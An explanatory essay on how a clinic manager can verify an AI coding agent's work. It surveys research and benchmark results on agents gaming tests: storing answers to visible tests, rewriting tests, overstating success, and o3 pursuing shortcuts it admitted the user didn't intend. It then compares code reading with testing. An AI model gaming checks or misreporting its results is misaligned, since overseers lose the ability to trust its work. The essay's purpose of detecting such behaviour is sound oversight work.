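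When an agent can succeed at a task honestly, investigators have to search its runs for gaming. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes two ways it did this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). For tasks with no maximum score, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found gaming, they read every run of the same task and found far more cases. For tasks with a maximum score, a second AI model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates of gaming may be higher.

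OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on METR's general software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. Gaming was more than 43 times as common across the research tasks as across the general ones, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Human testers worked on the same tasks for a cash bonus, and METR knew of only one who had gamed the score in a comparable way.

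### Visible tests and held-out tests

Impossible tasks show what agents do when there is no honest way to pass. In ordinary work there usually is one, and a held-out test, which the agent can't see, then helps to show whether it took it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 large tasks on this principle, from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would, and require nothing that the written specification doesn't. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

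Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out)

Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, so the models differed mainly in their held-out scores. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the software around it chose which versions to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps. Gaps also grew with program size: the largest was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

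In one run, the task was to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version contained no compiler, only a stored answer for each visible test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software selected the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

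Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and didn't make them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping feature couldn't find columns that its joining feature had added. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, though they include it in the gap. It falls somewhere between accident and gaming, since no one intended the features to fail together, but over repeated revisions the agents kept whatever passed tests of single features.

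Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and lacks only feedback. The invented example also fits this, since the 40 jobs beyond the agent's ability would still not be good if the manager checked more of the screen.

### Rates by model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes newer results on impossible coding problems, and the web page *Reward Hacking* summarises these results. Rogero collects further measurements, including METR's result for Opus 4.6 on the MirrorCode tasks and a Cursor study of the established benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

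| Model | Tasks | Measured by | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | General software tasks | METR | 0.7% of runs |
| o3 | Repairs with contradictory tests | Zhong and colleagues | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs with contradictory tests | Zhong and colleagues | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Repairs with contradictory tests | Zhong and colleagues | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Anthropic | 45.0% |
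| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Anthropic | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | METR | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | Cursor | 63% of successes |

The rows don't form a ranking. Opus 4.6 alone has rates of 45% and 80%, because the tasks differ and METR's figure also counts failed attempts. In Cursor's audit of 731 runs, which an AI model carried out, a success counted as gamed if the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieving a solution ruins a test of ability, but it might be good work at the clinic, where the manager wants a working calendar and doesn't mind where the agent found it.

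Rogero notes that studies disagree about whether more capable models game more. In *ImpossibleBench* more capable models generally gamed more, though Claude models were an exception, while in *SpecBench* they gamed less. The benchmarks' designs may explain much of the disagreement. A more capable model can do more of the *SpecBench* tasks properly, so it has less need of a shortcut, but the *ImpossibleBench* tasks are impossible to do properly, so extra ability can only help a model find a shortcut.

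Rates in everyday use are much lower. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the review of their work, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulations of real coding tasks from its own staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest rate in the company's chart as about a quarter of one percent. On more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI's safety overview for the later GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many serious flags as for Sol. Both OpenAI figures cover all kinds of misbehaviour, not just gaming.

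At a rate of a quarter of one percent, a company that gives agents 10,000 tasks a month would have about 25 such cases a month. Sol behaved far worse on tests. According to Rogero, it gamed METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated on that setup, and METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of Sol's ability.

### Ambiguous instructions and faulty tests

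A sceptic could say that much of this is confusion. If an employer's instructions and tests conflict, an agent might reasonably guess that the instructions are out of date and follow the tests. *ImpossibleBench* provides good evidence for this view. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the loosest instructions were to implement the specification and "pass all tests", which was impossible. GPT-5 gamed 92% of these problems under those instructions but 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test, so most of the gaming was a response to the wording.

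Stricter wording had less effect in other cases. On the short problems, o3's rate was still 33%, and on the realistic repairs, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. All the repair rates in the table were measured under strict instructions.

Some cases remain ambiguous even after people have read them. One agent kept an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and said that older programs might depend on it. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. METR counted runs in which o3 searched for an answer key that didn't exist, but admits it's unclear whether this is cheating. It left another task out of its count because the models might have forgotten a rule.

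Failing a held-out test is even weaker evidence of gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how gaming arises in training, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove gaming. The study counts a solution as gamed only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. By that standard, the compiler that stored answers is gaming, but the database that couldn't combine its features is probably just bad work. The *SpecBench* gaps are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents game tests, though they measure how far a visible score can mislead.

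Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain every case of gaming. After o3 planned one of its shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On another task, o3 gamed 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 70% when told not to reward hack. With only 20 runs for each wording, those rates are hard to tell apart, but if o3 had merely misunderstood, the rate should have fallen further. Training can also produce gaming. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to game when rewarded for coding results, and prohibitions delayed and reduced the gaming but didn't prevent it.

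So the sceptic is right about many of the high rates, especially those from impossible tasks with loose instructions, but wrong about the rest. For the clinic, the distinction mainly affects the remedy. If the manager has written 48 hours in one place and 24 in another, she should correct the contradiction and tell the agent to ask when in doubt. But no reading of her request supports a function that returns "refund due" for every case outside the three tests.

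### When the preview is the check

METR found in 2025 that gamed code that didn't work was usually easy to spot by glancing at the code or even by using the program. The compiler with stored answers is similar, since it would fail on the first new program a user gave it. METR's finding seems to favour previews, but the agents were working for an automated score, and nobody had selected their work for how it looked to a person.

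If the preview decides whether work is accepted, selection favours work with a good preview. The robot hand is the clearest example. There is little direct evidence for coding agents, because nearly all the studies above use automated tests as the check. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's set of impossible tasks in a graphical interface, where Mythos Preview gamed 13.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 gamed 24.0%. Those figures show that gaming isn't confined to code, but not how often a person looking at the screen would have been fooled.

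A check remains useful if it wasn't used to select the work. In the invented example with five attempts, 33 faulty jobs and 60 good ones looked right. Suppose the manager applies a second check that the agent has never seen and that, like the first, passes 30% of faulty work. It would reject 23 of the 33 faulty jobs, raising the share of good work among the remaining jobs from 64% to 86%.

The manager can check the cancellation rule this way by cancelling an appointment for tomorrow morning. If the site grants the refund and she reports exactly what she tried, the agent can see that test too and could add a fourth stored answer to pass it. Next time, she should cancel one appointment 47 hours ahead and another 49 hours ahead, without announcing either.

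## What reading the code and logs adds, and what it still misses

The manager can catch the faulty cancellation rule with two unannounced cancellations. A programmer who opened the function would see the stored answers at once and need no test. Reading is clearly better for that fault, but less obviously better in general. Researchers have compared reading code with running it since the 1970s.

### Reading compared with running

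In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 74 people, including 32 professionals who wrote satellite software, to find the faults in programs of 145 to 365 lines. Everyone used three methods, each on a different program.

Code readers got the specification and the code but couldn't run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, built up a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers got the specification and the running program but never saw the code, so they are the closest to a supervisor with a live preview. Structural testers saw the code, wrote tests to run every line, and only then got the specification to judge the results.

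The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading and 4.5 by functional testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour against 1.8. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing. The table gives the average share of faults found across all participants.

| Kind of fault | Example from the programs | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
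|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A graph has the wrong scale | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Initialization | The line length starts at 31, not 30 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Interface | A record with the key "ZZZ" ends the input early | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control | "Add" overwrites an existing record | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data | Nothing checks whether the dictionary is full | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Cosmetic | An error message has a spelling mistake | 17% | 8% | 8% |
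| All faults | | 54% | 55% | 41% |

Readers and functional testers differed significantly on only two of the six kinds of fault. Readers found more interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. The database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so a real record with that key made the program ignore everything after it. A reader can see the marker in the code, but a tester would find the fault only by happening to type "ZZZ". Functional testers found more control faults, in which the program takes the wrong branch. Adding a record that already exists is a natural test, and the result is easy to recognise.

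Structural testers found only 39% of faults of omission, where the programmer left something out, compared with 56% for readers and 61% for functional testers. Structural testers had planned their tests from the code alone, which doesn't show what was left out. A programmer who reviews the clinic's records page without knowing that patients may see only their own records could likewise overlook a missing check for that rule.

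Basili and Selby also recorded every test, so they could tell which faults had become visible in the output. The tests exposed 68% of the faults, and the testers noticed 70% of those, or about 48% of all the faults. They missed the rest of the visible faults even though they were looking for mistakes and had the specification next to them. When the misspelt error message appeared on the screen, they failed to report it 73% of the time.

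The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79, but the estimates of functional testers, who only used the program, had no relationship with their actual results.

Code reading did less well in later experiments. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, by Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, reports a similar experiment run eight times with students at four universities. Six runs included code reading, and both kinds of testing beat it.

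However, they credited testers with finding a fault whenever the test made the failure visible, even if the tester missed it, while readers had to report the fault. By that measure, Basili and Selby's testers would score 68% and their readers 54%, so the way of counting may explain much of the disagreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, by Roper, Wood and Miller, tested 47 students and found that the methods were broadly similar and that the better choice depended on the program and its faults.

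These results suggest that one person using one method finds about half the faults in a small program, and that reading the code turns up somewhat different faults from running it. The clinic's site is far larger than these programs and has no complete specification, so either method would probably do worse there.

### Code that works but is hard to change

These experiments counted only faults that make a program do something wrong. When reviewers can report any issue, most of the issues they report don't cause wrong behavior.

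Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. They counted anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality. After removing false alarms, they found that 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned how easily people could understand and change the code. The rest concerned what the code did.

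*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio of 75 to 25 for more than 1,400 changes made during reviews in two projects. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than expected and also spread knowledge within a team.

Poor structure includes misleading names, code that never runs and rules that appear in several places. Suppose the clinic's agent wrote the 48-hour rule separately into the cancellation page, the reminder e-mail and the office page. All three copies agree, so the site behaves correctly and nobody can find the problem by using it. Next year the manager asks for 24 hours, and the agent updates the e-mail and the office page but misses the cancellation page. Patients then read in the e-mail that they can cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment, but the cancellation page still applies the 48-hour limit.

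Until that change, the four-step model has no error to trace, because no input would put the program in a wrong state. A preview can't reveal the problem, even with perfect data and a perfect viewer, and neither can a unit-level test.

The company's developers had briefly tested their code before each review, which removed some of the functional faults, so the 77% doesn't mean that reviewers are bad at finding wrong behaviour. About a tenth of the findings on ease of change concerned layout, such as indentation, and formatting tools can correct most of that.

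The rest is worth finding only if someone will change the program later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments with pairs of programs that did the same thing but differed in structure. People took 28% to 36% longer to change or repair the one with the worse structure.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

An agent can do well on tests and still leave work for a reviewer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read one solution for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to be merged into its project.

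Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other quality problems, such as being hard to read. One got the main function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, compared with the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken the original developers.

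One of the published solutions contains a small example of poor structure. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any emoji. Its code counts characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero. The count is always at least one, so the check does nothing. The function still returns the right result for an empty text, so tests of its results can't reveal the useless check, and the next programmer will have to work out why it is there.

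METR also found and excluded several runs in which the agent had looked up the human solution on the internet. The finished code from such a run might look excellent, and an overseer could tell where it came from only by reading the log.

METR's staff had reviewed only four solutions, and they were judging by other people's standards. The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

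The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and, based on METR's averages, about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The AI rate is about 55% of the human rate, so even after allowing for strict or inconsistent reviewers, roughly half of the passing AI patches were not good enough. Some broke the project's style rules, but others damaged other code or didn't solve the problem, and the tests didn't detect these failures.

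Inspection also has limits. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though their own projects had once accepted all of them. They rated these patches as 90% finished on average, so they probably disagreed mostly about final details, but a reviewer's yes or no is still a noisy measure of whether a change is acceptable.

The newest model in the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would, and METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but code can still pass tests without being good enough to merge.

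### Errors that agents build on

An unnoticed fault does more harm if the agent goes on to extend its own work. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent agents on 73 features from real projects. The agents received each feature in 2 to 10 stages. For one feature, the agent first wrote a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then extended the feature to accept files.

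The agents kept their own code from stage to stage, and nobody told them whether they had passed the hidden tests. A manager who glances at a preview and sends the next request gives an agent just as little information about faults the preview doesn't show.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features. For the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents delivered the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, which suggests that differences in feature difficulty explain little of it.

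In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them. Finding the error seems to be harder for agents than repairing it. If so, a supervisor who can say "the first stage is broken" may help a great deal even without being able to fix anything, though the experiment didn't test this. AI models classified the agents' behaviour from the logs, and a person who checked 60 cases without seeing the models' answers agreed on 56.

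The agents' own tests gave them little help.

| Result of the agent's last test | Stages that then passed the hidden tests for new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| All stages, whatever the result | 50.4% |

Learning that an agent's own tests passed should therefore raise a supervisor's estimate by only about two percentage points. Tests that covered every requirement were not much better, since 54.9% of the stages with such tests passed the hidden tests. A test can cover a requirement but check for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages that passed such tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34, the specifications explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong, so a person could have found the mistake by comparing the tests with the specifications.

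When their last test failed, agents usually called the failure unrelated to their work (321 of 367 stages), but they had first run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages. A supervisor can look for that check in a log without understanding the code. Its absence shouldn't count for too much, though, because stages that ended with a failed test passed the hidden tests almost as often as the others, so the agents must often have been right.

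An overseer who previews the latest feature also learns little about earlier ones. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature.

In runs without any earlier failure, agents passed between 67% and 78% of later stages, with no downward trend. This is evidence against the worry that poor structure quickly makes agents' code harder to extend, since later stages should then have gone worse even in these runs. But the features averaged fewer than four stages, and the runs that got that far without a failure may have had the best code, so the result doesn't show what happens after a year of changes.

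### The same judge with more to see

The clearest evidence that reading the code and logs helps comes from experiments that change only what the judge can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) did this with research papers from AI systems that run experiments and write up the results. Auditors looked for four kinds of problem, using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. They did about as well as guessing when they had only the paper, and adding the logs and code made them more accurate on all four kinds, by margins far too large to be due to chance.

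One problem is that a system can choose which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose it tries 20 variations of a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the paper truthfully describes only that variation, even a careful reader won't learn about the other 19 without the log, which contains all 20.

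A similar experiment on software would give the same judges screenshots, the code, or both, and count the faults they find. No such comparison has turned up, so it is unknown how much reading the code helps someone judge a website. Unlike a research paper, a screenshot doesn't describe how the work was done, so judges who see only screenshots may be even worse off than judges who see only a paper.

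But more access doesn't guarantee a good review. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, the rules that agents read before working on a project. They collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files, then asked three AI reviewers to examine the same changes with access to the whole project. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human concerns.

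People often objected that a rule was untrue, unnecessary or out of date. One rule told agents to use a version of a programming language that didn't exist yet. The scoring counted an AI reviewer's comment only if it raised the same concern as the human one, so the AI reviewers may have made other useful points that weren't counted. They may also do better on code, which they can check against tests.

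Yang and colleagues found that 71.9% of 2,870 changes to instruction files got no substantive review from anyone. They included only changes on which someone other than the author had commented, so the share among all changes is probably higher.

### Why people stopped reading machine code

Some people would say that nobody should have to read an agent's code, just as hardly anyone today reads what a compiler produces. Programmers wrote the machine's instructions themselves until compilers took over that work, starting with languages such as FORTRAN in 1957. An agent also turns a description that people understand into something they would rather not read. Software survived the move to compilers, so it might also survive people not reading agents' code.

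People could stop reading partly because the translation was reliable, as the argument assumes, but also because they had other ways to check it. Ferris and Bonilla list some of these: mathematical proofs of correctness from 1967, standard test suites from 1973, automatic checks of each translation from 1998, a fully verified compiler in 2009, and tests that run random programs through several compilers and compare the results.

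Most of these methods came long after people had begun to trust compilers, so wide use must have mattered more in the early years. Thousands of programmers ran their work through the same compiler, and when one of them found a fault, the compiler's makers could fix it for everyone. The agent wrote the clinic's refund function last week, and only the clinic uses it, so it hasn't been tested by wide use.

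The argument also assumes that the input determines the correct output. A line of FORTRAN has a defined meaning, so there is a right translation. A request like "Patients should get their money back if they cancel in time" leaves open how long "in time" is and whether a discount counts. The agent has to decide, and the code may be the only record of what it decided. If the manager doesn't read the code, she has only her own two sentences to go on, whereas a programmer who doesn't read machine code can still read the source program.

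Finally, unlike compilers, agents sometimes rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass, as the experiments with impossible tasks showed. They can also change stored data while they work. The tests therefore can't replace reading unless someone prevents the agent from changing them.

The comparison works better for some tasks. If the clinic already had a correct booking program and wanted it rewritten in another programming language, software could run both versions on thousands of bookings and report every difference, which would be stronger evidence than any reader's opinion.

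Even without an old version, the manager could have two agents write the refund function separately, then run both versions on the same bookings. If one refunds the list price and the other the amount paid, their results will differ on the first discounted booking, and the manager can decide which is right. The method fails if both agents make the same wrong assumption.

METR considers it possible but somewhat unlikely that poor structure will stop mattering once only agents work on the code, because good structure seems useful for any large project. People may also have to take over the code again. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When the same people had to extend the program without an agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

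So the analogy supports giving up reading the code when there is a better way to check it, and the agent's own tests are not yet good enough.

### What to read and what to ask for instead

Reading all the code and logs takes a lot of work. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspection works but uncertainty about whether it is worth the cost. Code now takes much less work to produce than it did then.

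The students in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study spent an average of 88 minutes preparing to review 188 lines. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer who said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At the students' pace, one person would need about 78 hours, or about two working weeks, to read 10,000 lines. Professionals read faster, but going by the older experiments, they would still miss a large share of the faults.

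The amount of work to review is still growing. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated the hours, so the exact number is uncertain.

Targeted evidence is much cheaper because it answers one question about the artifact at a time. The clinic's manager could ask for the following.

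| Question | Evidence | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open what? | A list of pages and roles produced from the running site, with one forbidden attempt for each page | A page that isn't on the list |
| Is there a usable backup? | Last night's copy, restored and opened | A backup that fails next month |
| Does the refund follow the rule? | Unannounced cancellations, compared with the payment records | A case nobody tried, such as the night the clocks change |
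| Did the agent weaken its own tests? | A list of the test files it changed | A test that was wrong from the start |

Someone with technical skills would have to set up the restored backup, but the manager can judge all four results without reading code. The evidence has to come from the system itself, because a permission list that the agent writes from memory may not match the site's actual permissions.

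Held-out tests also give false alarms. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution, so a correct program that solves the problem another way may fail. This may not happen often with well-chosen tests. When METR had maintainers look at rejected patches for 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. If the clinic's site fails a held-out test, the manager should first check that the test follows from the clinic's rules.

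A more basic weakness of targeted evidence is that somebody has to think of the question. None of the four rows would reveal the three copies of the 48-hour rule. To find those, the clinic needs a programmer to read some of the code, but not all of it. The code that handles refunds, permissions and deletions might be 200 of the site's 10,000 lines, which would take about an hour and a half to read at the students' pace.

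The programmer should have the clinic's rules, since a reader without them can't see what is missing. In the same hour and a half, the programmer may also find something the manager would never have asked about, such as a line left over from testing that e-mails a copy of every booking to a stranger.
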